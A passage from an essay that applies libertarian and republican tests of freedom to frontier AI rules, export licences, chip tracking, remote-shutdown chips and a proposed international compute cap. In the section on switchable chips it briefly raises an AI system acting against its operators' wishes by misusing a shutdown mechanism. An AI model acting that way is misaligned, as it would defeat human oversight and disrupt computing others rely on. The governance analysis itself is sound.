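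Moen thinks this leaves republicans with a dilemma. If they ask only for enough protection to pass the eyeball test, they will recommend the same institutions as a careful defender of non-interference. If they ask for more, citizens will have to watch officials actively and expect their neighbours to do so too. A state that fostered such habits would favour one view of the good life over others, which Pettit doesn't want. Pettit asks citizens only to be ready to protest when "the red lights go on".

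For an AI agency, the standby version might mean that researchers and journalists can challenge a suspicious approval when they come across one. The more demanding version would expect ordinary citizens to look for suspicious approvals, and Moen seems right that this is a lot to ask. But republican and libertarian judgements can also differ over laws that reduce people's options without giving anyone extra protection.

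### A ban under democratic control

Regime C bans all 100 runs. The legislature passed the ban after an open debate, it applies to everyone equally, and courts can correct mistakes in enforcing it. It lapses after five years unless a new legislature renews it. Nobody has good evidence that the runs are dangerous, but most voters would rather do without models of that size.

A libertarian condemns this ban outright. It stops 100 runs, while the agency stopped 5 and the minister stopped 1, and voters' distaste for large models does not justify it under any of the three libertarian standards. The ban is largely unobjectionable under the domination test alone, because no official can single out a developer or sell exemptions, and the people who made the rule can repeal it.

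Regime C still involves some domination. Ingham and Lovett (2022), in *Domination and democratic legislation*, argue that legislative authority always creates a new site of domination, even when it is democratic. They defend democratic procedures because these keep the domination to a minimum. Developers are a small minority, and a majority that can ban their work has some power over them. But under Regime C they are protected by votes, courts and an expiry date, while under Regime B they depend entirely on the minister's goodwill.

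Evidence of danger would change the libertarian's answer more than the republican's. If the runs threatened mass casualties, a libertarian who wanted to maximise everyone's overall freedom could support the ban, because it would protect more options than it closed. Goldwater similarly explains the appeal of government regulation as interference that prevents worse interference. The domination test depends only on who controls the decision, so it gives the same answer whether the runs are deadly or harmless and can't show whether a ban is a good idea.

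The philosophers Charles Larmore and Steven Wall base a general objection to republicanism on this gap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it through an imagined community that regulates life in the smallest detail, always under rules that everyone knows and nobody can bend. Its members would be well protected from arbitrary power but would have hardly any choices left. Most people wouldn't want to live there, which suggests that they value non-interference for its own sake.

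The encyclopedia rejects the view that only domination matters and that people dislike interference merely because it so often comes with arbitrary power. A republican could hold this view, but would then have to deny that anything is wrong with the over-regulated community.

Pettit's early answer distinguished what compromises freedom from what conditions it. Arbitrary power compromises a person's freedom, whereas a lack of means or opportunities only conditions it by leaving her less able to use it. A controlled law can have the same effect as a lack of means. In his 2024 chapter, Pettit adds that someone who lacks the capacity to take an option isn't a candidate for freedom in that choice. On this account, Regime C leaves the developers undominated but with less room to use their freedom. A republican can count that against the ban, though Pettit's distinction doesn't settle how much it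 should count.

Other republicans treat non-interference as a separate good. According to the encyclopedia, Skinner gives the two roughly equal value, while Viroli and, in his later work, Pettit rank non-domination higher. Ingham and Lovett read Skinner and Viroli as holding that freedom itself requires both non-domination and non-interference. On that view, Regime C reduces the developers' freedom as well as their choices.

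Republicans could choose differently between Regimes A and C depending on how much weight they give to non-interference. Officials in Regime A still have to judge whether each run meets the criteria, while Regime C's flat ban leaves them almost nothing to judge. A republican who gave non-domination strict priority might therefore have to prefer banning all 100 runs to licensing 95 of them, just to remove the officials' remaining discretion. In an exchange published with *Response to Eric MacGilvray's Review of The Well-Ordered Republic*, MacGilvray describes strict priority as the new element in the republican revival and notes that Lovett cautiously retreats from it. Lovett has good reason to retreat, since a republican who wants to allow the 95 runs has to accept that non-interference also matters and can justify leaving the agency a little discretion.

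## Applying both tests to registration, audits and licences

By December 2026, the European Union, California and Illinois had adopted frontier AI laws that impose duties such as notifying the government, publishing safety plans and hiring auditors. These duties are lighter than a licence, and none of the laws requires a developer to get official approval before training or releasing a model. A libertarian looks mainly at how burdensome each duty is, and a republican at who can change it or act on the results.

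### Notification and disclosure

Under the EU's AI Act, a provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model reaching 10^25 FLOP or of learning that it will. The provider can argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size, and the Commission decides whether to accept the argument. The Commission can also apply the same duties to a smaller model, using criteria in an annex to the act.

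California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026, as the National Law Review notes. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers must publish a report when they release such a model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which the state does not approve in advance.

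Both laws resemble the poison register that Mill preferred to a doctor's certificate, so a libertarian who reasons as he did can accept them. A follower of Nozick would object that they burden developers who have harmed nobody, though less than a licence would. Both libertarians would firmly oppose SB 53 if an amendment let an official reject a company's framework as inadequate, because the company could then operate only with a framework the official approved, which would turn the disclosure duty into a licence.

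A republican would care who can change the threshold. California's Department of Technology can recommend a new definition of a frontier model, but only the legislature can adopt it. In the EU, the Commission can change the threshold itself through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council of member governments objects. This gives Parliament and the Council a check on the Commission, but a republican would object that opponents of a change have to assemble a majority in time to block it. Requiring Parliament to approve each change would remove most of this objection. Letting California's department change the threshold by itself would raise the same objection there, more strongly.

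SB 53 also leaves the public dependent on others. Anyone can read a company's framework, but the company chooses how much risk to tolerate, and only the state attorney general can enforce the act.

### Audits

Illinois went further in July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315). The House had passed it 110–0 and the Senate 52–5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Its definitions and thresholds closely follow those in the California and New York laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Its main addition is an annual audit by an independent third party, which Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) treats as a move from transparency to verification.

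The audit duty begins in January 2028 and applies to frontier developers with revenue above $500 million. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) adds that only the attorney general can enforce the act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version the Illinois Senate passed counts fine-tuning towards the 10^26 threshold, so a developer can't stay below it by dividing training into stages.

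An audit interferes more than a report does, because the company must pay an outsider and open its records. Libertarians will disagree about whether the revenue limit makes this acceptable. On Nozick's view, a rich company has the same rights as a poor one. Under a test like Montana's, the limit helps the state to show that the requirement is narrowly tailored. But revenue is an odd measure of danger, because a well-funded laboratory with few customers could train an equally dangerous model and escape the audit.

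Making the audit voluntary would satisfy most libertarians, and California has done this in a law the governor signed on 9 September 2026 (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). By 2028 a state agency must publish criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Developers don't have to hire one. If someone sues over harm from a model, the fact that an audit took place is relevant but not conclusive.

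An earlier draft, which CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) summarises, offered developers more. Courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. Pettit doesn't count a reward as interference if people can refuse it, so on his view the presumption would not have interfered with developers. But it would have made compensation harder for injured people to win, which a follower of Nozick has good reason to resist.

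The compulsory part of California's scheme applies to the auditors. A companion law that the governor signed the same day requires anyone who sells or conducts certain AI audits to register with the state from January 2029, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A libertarian will therefore find more interference with auditors than with the companies they audit.

The Illinois act mostly passes the republican test, because the auditor can't stop a model and the attorney general's powers are limited to penalties for breaking the act. That would change if an adverse audit automatically took a model off the market without appeal, since a private firm would then hold great power over the developer. But the act gives citizens no right to sue, so they depend on the attorney general's willingness to pursue a powerful company. If the attorney general had to publish reasons for dropping a case,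 that decision would be easier to contest.

A republican would look at the California agency's power over auditors. Under SB 813, the agency can suspend or end an auditor's designation for several reasons, including conduct that "reasonably calls into question" the auditor's integrity, objectivity or competence. The bill provides no specific appeal, so an auditor whose business depended on the designation might hesitate to criticise the agency, even if a court would eventually hear the case. A quick, independent appeal would largely solve this.

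Some observers expect California to make audits compulsory later. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told MLex (2026) that "2027 is going to be the year of the AI audit". A libertarian may oppose SB 813 now to prevent compulsory audits. In Pettit's terms, that prospect is only a risk of future domination, because no Californian official can yet order an audit under SB 813.

### Restricting a model after release

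On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents and, if these are insufficient, evaluate a model through an interface or its source code. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the act's panel of independent scientists. It may then request that the provider comply with the act, reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability or withdraw it. A provider that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

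Unlike a licence, this arrangement lets a developer release a model without waiting for approval. The Commission has to begin the case and gather the evidence, so it bears the burden of proof, roughly as Mill wanted. Mill could accept the withdrawal of a model that posed a definite risk to others, but he would have more trouble with withdrawal as a punishment for missing paperwork. A libertarian amendment would therefore allow market restrictions only where danger had been proven. If the EU instead kept every large model off the market until the Commission had evaluated it, even moderate libertarians would object.

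The republican finds strong checks on fines. A provider can respond to the Commission's preliminary findings, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The criteria for restricting a model are weaker. The Commission can request measures to reduce a risk only after an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk. The next clause, on restricting or withdrawing a model, omits that condition, so the request need only be "necessary and appropriate". EU courts would probably insist on proportionality, but the legislature could simply add the condition there too. The republican gives the rules qualified approval, but would oppose them if the court lost its power to review fines.

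The act also gives businesses that build on a model an express right to complain to the Commission's AI Office about the model's provider. Ordinary users have no such right, which is a gap in public contestation.

Some Americans want a similar power. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, called that month for government authority to halt deployment of catastrophically risky models. The results of both tests would depend on how a statute defined "catastrophically risky" and who decided which models qualified.

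### A bill that requires testing before release

U.S. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* on 29 September 2025. It would prohibit developers from releasing a model trained with more than 10^26 operations unless they joined a testing programme at the Department of Energy. Developers would also have to give the department any code, training data, model weights or other materials it requested. The penalty for violations would be at least $1 million a day, with no maximum.

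The Senate referred the bill to its commerce committee, and in June 2026 LegisLetter's *S. 2938* (2025) still listed that referral as the latest action. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027. Its text is short enough to compare with the whole republican checklist.

| Feature | What the bill provides | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Statutory purpose | To give Congress test data for federal oversight and help it protect citizens | Met |
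| Published criteria | A clear threshold, but no definition of taking part and no complete list of materials | Partly met |
| Reasons given | Participants receive a report on test results, but no explanation of demands for materials | Partly met |
| Independent appeal | None in the bill, though general administrative law may allow a lawsuit | Weak |
| Public contestation | Classified testing and no procedure for outsiders to object | Not met |
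| Expiry | The programme ends after seven years unless Congress renews it | Met |

The bill does not require a model to pass its tests. A developer who joins the programme and hands over everything may release her model even if the tests go badly, but one who refuses to hand over the weights of a harmless model may not release it. Someone who accepts Mill's harm principle should object to this, because the ban depends on whether a developer cooperates rather than on how dangerous her model is.

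The energy secretary's power comes from requesting materials. These must be "necessary to carry out the program", but the bill sets no deadline for finishing the tests and no procedure for disputing what is necessary. An official could hold up a release by asking for another dataset every month. Few developers would risk $1 million a day by refusing and hoping a court agreed with them. The bill also doesn't limit what the department may do with the weights.

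Timing causes other problems. The department has 90 days to set up the programme, but the ban on release isn't delayed to match. Read literally, the ban would stop everyone from releasing a covered model until there was a programme to join. The programme would end after seven years, but the ban has no expiry date, which creates a similar problem. A court would probably avoid both results, but developers shouldn't have to rely on that.

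The bill also defines a developer to include anyone who owns or "substantially modifies" a covered system for use in commerce. A start-up that adapts an open model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations might have to join the programme, even if it did almost none of the training. This weakens the usual defence that a 10^26 threshold affects only a few large companies.

The bill does better than the EU's AI Act on the threshold. The secretary can propose a new definition of a covered system, but the definition takes effect only if Congress enacts a joint resolution approving it.

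A republican could support the bill with a few amendments: a complete list of materials, a 60-day deadline after which release becomes lawful, a fast appeal to a court, limits on the use of weights, and a published summary that outside researchers could challenge. The amended bill would still ban release without government testing, so a libertarian who accepts the harm principle would oppose it unless Congress made testing voluntary or banned only the release of models that testers had found seriously dangerous. A developer who wanted to publish her weights could separately argue that the ban was a prior restraint.

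The libertarian's amendment would confine the ban to dangerous models, which would spare the developers of safe ones. But it would also let officials refuse release because of test results, which they cannot do under the present text, and this would make the republican's amendment more urgent.

Opponents also worry about what would follow the bill. The department would have to recommend to Congress a permanent system of oversight, including licensing requirements and proposals for automated monitoring of AI hardware. It would also develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence, including "potential nationalization". The bill alone could not put any of these into effect. A libertarian can reasonably see them as a warning of later controls, whereas a republican will care more that Congress would still decide whether to adopt them.

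### Licensing the company

The political theorist Danielle Allen and her co-authors have proposed licensing leading AI firms. In *A Roadmap for Governing AI* (2025), they argue from what they call power-sharing liberalism, which treats positive liberties, such as taking part in self-government, as central, alongside protection from interference. They want AI governance to promote human flourishing as well as prevent harm, and recommend large investments in public goods and democracy.

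Licensing a company can be less intrusive from day to day than approving each model, because the company may release several models under one licence. But losing the licence could close the whole business. A libertarian would object to the state deciding who may enter a trade, and would prefer liability and compulsory insurance for the dangerous parts of it. Requiring a licence only for specified hazardous activities would answer some of this objection, but not Nozick's complaint about restricting developers before anyone has shown they are dangerous.

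A republican would worry that managers might defer to the agency for fear of losing the licence. Allen's emphasis on sharing power suggests giving citizens a formal right to challenge both grants and refusals. But human flourishing would be a poor licensing criterion, because an official could use it to justify almost any decision. A republican version would list the safety failures for which a company can lose its licence and promote flourishing through public investment.

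### Regulatory capture

Rules like these are open to regulatory capture. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often obtain regulation for their own benefit, partly because it can keep out new rivals. An AI licence could keep out start-ups by requiring a $50 million test that only large companies could easily afford.

The libertarian objection is that such a rule interferes with the start-up without protecting anyone. The start-up's customers also lose an option, which Mill would have considered the more serious complaint. The simplest libertarian remedy is not to require a licence, because then companies cannot use one against their competitors.

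When companies capture a licensing agency, a republican objects that it answers to them instead of the public, even if capture makes regulation looser. Suppose the agency approves every application without reading it, from large developers and newcomers alike. No training run is blocked, so a libertarian has little to object to unless a model harms someone. But the public depends on the companies to behave well, while believing that the agency is checking them. Abolishing the licence would remove that false assurance but would not give the public any more control.

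SB 813 shows how difficult capture is to prevent. Its working groups must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, but the agency need only consult consumer, labour and civil-society groups "as appropriate". Including competitors makes it harder for one company to write the standards for itself, but established companies could still agree on standards that newcomers can't meet. Guaranteed seats for outside groups would help with the republican objection, but a libertarian would care more that the audits remain voluntary.

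SB 813 lets the company under review pay its auditor the market rate, provided the fee doesn't depend on the result, but the company can still choose a more lenient auditor the next year. A federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, tries to counter this by having the government license auditors and revoke a licence when an auditor's work proves unreliable, according to Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification. This gives auditors a reason to be strict, but it also makes them depend on the government, so the republican checklist has to cover their licences as well.

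Showing capture requires evidence that the rules or their enforcement favour an industry at the public's expense, and industry involvement alone doesn't prove that. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom as the bill's source, but advocacy groups often draft legislation, and Fathom isn't an AI developer.

### Federal preemption of state laws

Federal law can preempt, or displace, state law. Preemption would remove duties from developers, but it would also remove state legislatures and attorneys general as a check on AI companies and on a federal regulator that might be captured.

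Congress had not enacted a general preemption of state AI laws by early December 2026. The Senate voted 99–1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. The bill covers developers that train models using more than 10^26 operations. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting.

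The industry's case for preemption is partly libertarian. Matt Schruers, who leads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, argued that inconsistent state requirements are especially hard on small businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His association counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025. Developers would face less interference if preemption removed some of these laws without replacing them.

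The FRONTIER Act would replace state duties with federal ones. Developers would have to publish information, plan for severe risks, report incidents and submit to independent review, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. The federal duties would apply in every state, including Montana, despite its right-to-compute act. A libertarian therefore has to compare the two sets of duties, and may also worry that it is harder for a developer to leave the country than to leave a badly governed state.

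For a republican, it matters who preempts state AI laws. Executive Order 14365, which President Trump signed in December 2025, created a task force to challenge these laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. Judges decide the lawsuits, but the word "onerous" gives officials a good deal of discretion over the money, so a state might weaken a law just to stay in their favour.

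Colorado may be an example. xAI and the Justice Department sued over its 2024 AI Act, and the state replaced the act in May 2026 before any court had ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Federal pressure may have contributed, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Colorado's governor had expressed reservations about the act when he signed it.

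Preemption by Congress is easier for a republican to accept, since citizens of every state elect its members. But if Congress preempted state laws and a federal regulator then ignored violations by a favoured company, the Illinois attorney general could no longer use the state's audit law against that company. State legislatures also could not respond to a new danger while Congress was deadlocked. Obernolte and Trahan's earlier draft would have preempted state laws on model development for three years unless Congress renewed the provision. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, criticised a three-year limit because "Three years is a lifetime in AI".

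The same problem exists within states. The Illinois act prevents cities from making their own AI rules, so anyone who defends state authority against Congress should be able to explain why Chicago has a weaker claim against Illinois than Illinois has against Congress.

On 19 November, Trahan outlined a change to the federal bill that would turn its preemption clause into a floor, so that state laws survive if they protect the public more than the federal law does. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that she may proceed without Obernolte. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, which improves her chances in the Congress that begins in January 2027. She had not released a full text of her proposal by the end of November.

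Libertarians usually support preemption, but a federal floor would give them reason to oppose it, because developers would still have to meet the strictest state requirements and would have federal ones as well. A floor would restore the check that a republican wants, provided a court decides which state laws are "more protective" under criteria in the statute. That comparison could be difficult when laws differ in kind, for example if a state requires annual audits and federal law requires continuous monitoring. If a federal agency could settle such cases as it pleased, states would keep their laws only with its permission.

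## Applying both tests to chip controls, export licences and compute caps

The frontier AI laws of the EU, California and Illinois let developers use whatever chips they can afford. Chip controls let governments intervene earlier, by deciding who gets the hardware and what it can do.

Sastry and colleagues argued in 2024 that compute could help governments see who is developing powerful AI, steer chips towards beneficial uses and enforce rules. But they warned that governing compute could also damage civil liberties and entrench authoritarian regimes. They advised governments to leave consumer hardware alone and reserve compute controls for harms too large to compensate for afterwards. They wanted yearly reviews of thresholds, public comment on draft rules, and opportunities for judicial review. Since then, the US has made its chip exports depend more openly on official discretion, without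 several of these safeguards.

### Export licences for the H20 and H200

Anyone selling an advanced AI chip to a buyer in China needs a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department. Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to stay within earlier limits, but in April 2025 the government required a licence for that too. In August President Trump said that Nvidia would pay the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales to China in return for licences. Nvidia later told investors that the government had published no regulation requiring this payment.

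In December 2025 Trump announced on social media that Nvidia could ship the much more powerful H200 to "approved customers" in China, as quoted in Asianet Newsable's *Can Nvidia Really Reboot China Sales With Its H200 Export Pivot?* (2025). According to a legal analysis on JD Supra, the government would receive a 25% fee in return. But the rule that followed in January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), contains no such fee. The government instead charges a 25% import duty when the chips pass through the US for inspection on their way to China, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may explain why the government taxes the chips when they enter the country.

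The January rule replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for the H200 and similar or weaker chips. To qualify, an exporter must certify, among other things, that:

- the sale will not delay any order from an American customer
- China and Macau will receive no more than half as much computing performance, in total, as American customers have received from the same product
- the buyer is not a military user and will keep military users from reaching the chips remotely
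- an independent American laboratory will test a sample from every shipment

The rule gives the bureau power that is clearly arbitrary in the republican sense. An exporter who meets every condition still has no right to a licence, because the licensing policy is "discretionary" and the rule doesn't specify when the bureau must approve an application. The bureau can also disqualify a testing laboratory "at any time and for any reason", which suspends case-by-case review for every exporter using that laboratory until they choose another.

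Few outside checks limit this power. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 let the bureau issue the rule without public comment and exempts the bureau's decisions from most ordinary judicial review. A rejected exporter can appeal to the under secretary who runs the bureau. The encryption rules that Bernstein challenged limited appeals in much the same way.

A libertarian will prefer the January rule to the presumption of denial because it allows more sales between willing sellers and buyers. In the quarter ending in October 2026, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200 family, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). But parts of the rule are hard to justify under Mill's harm principle. Refusing chips to an army may prevent harm to others, but supplying American customers first does not make an H200 in Shanghai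 any safer. Most libertarians would accept the rule if Congress amended it to allow every sale unless the government showed that the particular buyer was likely to use the chips dangerously.

For a republican, the January rule changed much less, because officials already had much the same power through exceptions to the presumption of denial. Companies now have more reason to seek officials' favour, because approval has become a real prospect. *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, described the H200 decision as a sign of the strong personal relationship between Trump and Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive. If an official can also set a price for the licence, the company has to satisfy him as well as the written conditions. A published duty is easier to contest than a private deal, although the President imposed this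 one without a vote in Congress.

Congress could answer the republican objection by requiring the bureau to approve, within sixty days, every application that meets the published conditions. The bureau would have to give reasons for any refusal and defend them in court. A performance limit without exceptions would also remove the bureau's discretion, but it would block sales that the present rule allows, so a libertarian would like it less.

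Nvidia said on 17 November 2026 that it was no longer shipping licensed chips of this kind to China, and gave no reason. Reports say Nvidia chose to stop despite US approval, so the bureau still has power over other sales and sellers.

### Customer checks by cloud companies

A developer who can't buy chips may be able to rent them from a cloud company. President Biden's now-revoked executive order therefore told the Commerce Department to require cloud companies to identify foreign customers who rented enough compute for a training run of 10^26 operations. Sastry and colleagues put the cost of such a run at about $100 million or more, far beyond the means of any consumer, university laboratory or start-up.

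Customer checks have since become a condition of export licences. Under the January rule, an exporter must describe how the Chinese buyer will screen the chips' remote users and list intended remote customers based in China, Russia, Iran and several other places. On 16 November 2026 the administration also restricted chip sales to data centres in other countries that plan to serve Chinese companies remotely. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) cites a forecast from the investment bank Jefferies that this could cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in revenue the following year, although Nvidia expects other customers to buy the chips.

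Mill could accept a simple record of large customers, since it resembles his register of poison buyers. But the January rule also requires the exporter to verify that customers won't transfer model weights trained on the chips to anyone not named in the licence application, unless the bureau agrees. Read literally, this would require a Chinese laboratory to get an American official's permission before publishing such weights. A libertarian who accepts the record of customers should therefore oppose this condition. Removing it, and limiting the checks to very large rentals, would bring the rule close to Mill's register.

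Sastry and colleagues suggest that cloud companies could require audit results before renting out compute for a large deployment, and cut off customers who appear to break the rules. They don't want to leave these decisions to the companies, which have a financial reason to approve too many customers. A republican would add that a company afraid of losing its chip supply may reject too many. A customer who loses her account because an official privately hinted that she should may never learn why. The law could make the checks acceptable to a republican by requiring notice, reasons and a fast appeal to someone outside the company. If cloud companies had to drop anyone an official named, and the customer couldn't appeal, the republican would object even if officials had never named anyone.

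### Chips that report their location

Smugglers can move chips to another country after a lawful sale. The Chip Security Act, a bill that Representative Bill Huizenga introduced in May 2025, would bar companies from exporting advanced AI chips without a way to check the chips' location. Companies would also have to report credible signs that chips had been diverted, according to FDD Action (2026), which supports the bill. The checks could be physical or use software, according to an article in the Washington Examiner. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42–0 in March 2026, but neither chamber had passed it by then (FastDemocracy, *Chip Security Act*).

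A location check leaves the owner free to run any program she likes. But it reduces her privacy, and it interferes with the manufacturer, who can no longer export the chip without the check. A follower of Nozick would accept a tracking device that the buyer and seller agreed on but object to a compulsory one. Other libertarians might welcome compulsory tracking if it replaced export licences, because honest buyers could then get chips that officials now refuse them for fear of smuggling. They would oppose it if the government required tracking in addition to all its existing licences.

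For a republican, much depends on who receives the location data. An exporter who can see only that a chip has left its permitted country learns little about the owner, but an official who can follow every chip continuously can tell which small laboratory is expanding and where to send inspectors. The bill would pose little threat of domination if it limited the checks to identifying the country a chip is in, required the exporter to delete old records, and gave the owner a hearing before anyone acted on an alert.

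That would change if the chip also stopped working when it left its permitted country. The Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act* says the bill would also have the Commerce Department study other ways to secure chips. A study gives nobody power over a chip owner, but a later rule requiring remote shutdown would give the government a quick way to act on what it knew.

### Chips that officials can switch off

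In one design that Sastry and colleagues describe, a small processor on the chip holds a digital certificate that a regulator renews periodically. If the certificate expires, the chip stops or slows down. Such a chip could make sales freer at first. Export controls block chip sales to whole countries and companies partly because officials can't see what buyers will do with the chips. If officials could block only the dangerous uses, they could allow many more sales.

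A libertarian may therefore prefer a chip with a remote switch to no chip, though she would rather have one without a switch. A republican has more reason to hesitate, because a certificate that needs renewal gives the official power over the buyer for as long as the chip works, whereas under an ordinary export licence that power mostly ends once the chip arrives.

Sastry and colleagues also point out that a manufacturer could use the same technology to enforce its own terms of service. If a buyer agrees to those terms, a follower of Nozick has no complaint. But Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, so a buyer who dislikes its terms has few alternatives. A republican would want the limits on official power to apply to Nvidia as well.

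The switch is also a security risk. Sastry and colleagues warn that criminals, or an AI system acting against its operators' wishes, could use it to shut down computing that other people depend on. They think remote enforcement may be justified only if the expected harm from AI is extremely high. Ansari's survey found that these technologies were still years from general use, so governments have time to decide on the limits before anyone builds the switches into millions of chips.

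### Whether an unused switch already dominates

Suppose every chip in a data centre has a switch that no official has ever used. If an official has the keys and can use them more or less at will, the people who depend on the data centre are already dominated. If the chips contain the necessary circuits but nobody has working keys, those people face only what Pettit treats as a risk of domination.

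The law may forbid the official to use the remote switch without a court order, but the switch still lowers *c*, which in Ingham and Lovett's model is the trouble and risk of interfering. To close an ordinary data centre unlawfully, she needs police, engineers or managers to cooperate, and any of them may refuse, whereas with the switch she only has to send a command. A republican can therefore object to building the switch if only a legal penalty restrains her. Simpson's point that any crowd might combine against someone doesn't make this worry trivial, because the official doesn't need to persuade a crowd.

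A libertarian asks how likely the official is to use the switch and what people will give up to avoid its use. If she is very unlikely to use it and nobody changes their plans, the unused switch takes away little freedom. But making manufacturers install it and forbidding owners to remove it still interferes with both groups from the start.

Several technical limits would keep *c* high, and the most important is the chip's default setting. If a chip stops whenever its certificate expires, an official can close a data centre by not renewing the certificate, and a paperwork backlog can have the same effect. If the chip instead keeps running until it receives a valid stop order, someone has to issue that order, which leaves a record of who did.

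Another limit is to divide control among several parties. Sastry and colleagues discuss chips that start a large job only when several parties have signed it, and compare them to nuclear weapons that need more than one authorised person to unlock. They note that this could spread power but could also give enormous power to everyone with a veto. The effect depends on whether the signatures are needed to start a job or to stop it.

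Suppose five independent bodies hold keys, and each has a 10% chance of objecting to a particular training run. If all five must approve the run, it goes ahead only 59% of the time (0.9^5). If it goes ahead unless all five sign a stop order, they stop it about once in 100,000 cases (0.1^5). Requiring only three signatures on the stop order raises that to just under 1%. All three designs would stop a run that every body considered dangerous, but only the first lets any one body block a developer it dislikes. Stop orders take longer when more bodies must sign, so a republican has to accept some extra risk in an emergency.

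A chip could also have a fixed limit that nobody can change later. Sastry and colleagues describe chips that communicate at full speed only with a limited number of other chips, which makes it hard to link thousands of them for a large training run. If the manufacturer sets that number permanently, no official can lower it for a particular customer. But the limit also blocks harmless projects that need large clusters, so a libertarian would prefer a switch that officials used only against dangerous projects.

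These technical limits need legal ones too. A statute could restrict stop orders to large clusters and specified dangers, require a judge to hold one of the keys, and end any emergency shutdown after three days unless a court extended it. Owners should also receive compensation for mistaken shutdowns, as Nozick would want. A promise not to use the switch should not satisfy a republican without these limits, which would keep any single official from having much power even while the switch was unused.

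### An international cap on computation

Some researchers want governments to limit training everywhere. *Taking control* (2023) recommended a worldwide ban on training above 10^24 FLOP, with a multinational institution to enforce it. The technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, has since written a full draft treaty. It aims to prevent anyone from building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, until developers can do so safely. The proposal, from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, combines a cap with a licence:

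| Training computation | Rule in the draft agreement |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| From 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, then written approval from US and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned, unless the treaty's technical body makes an exception |
| Further training of older models above 10^23 FLOP | Banned, with the same possible exceptions |

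The cap of 10^24 FLOP is a hundred times lower than the threshold of 10^26 in California's law, and several existing models exceed it. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, so secretly breaking the cap on a small cluster would be impractical. The treaty would also allow remote shutdown of chips if inspectors could not verify how their owners were using them. Scher and colleagues call their numbers best guesses and accept that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement.

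The libertarian verdict depends heavily on how dangerous AI is. Scher and colleagues say that many experts put the chance that AI will cause human extinction at around 10%. If that is right, Nozick's reasons for prohibiting some risky acts fully apply, since nobody could compensate the victims. Requiring approval at 10^22 FLOP is harder to justify, because Scher and colleagues say that models of that size have so far appeared harmless. A libertarian convinced of the danger might accept the cap if the treaty dropped the approvals below it, while one who doubted the danger would reject both the cap and the approvals.

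The draft also bans research that would make AI more capable or efficient, including teaching and publishing it. A libertarian would want to remove this ban first, but doing so would make the cap harder to maintain. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10^24 FLOP today would need only 10^22 in a little over four years. The cap would have to keep falling to have the same effect, and would eventually restrict home computers.

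Republicans will find the flat ban easier to accept than the approvals required below its threshold, much as they could accept a rule-bound national ban on other grounds. Either inspector can refuse a training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP without giving reasons, and the draft provides no appeal to an independent court. Disputes go to an Executive Council whose initial members are the US and China. It decides by consensus, so either country could apparently block a finding against itself. The draft also permits a country to attack data centres as a last resort to prevent superintelligence. The council reviews the attack afterwards, but the US or China could veto a finding against its own attack.

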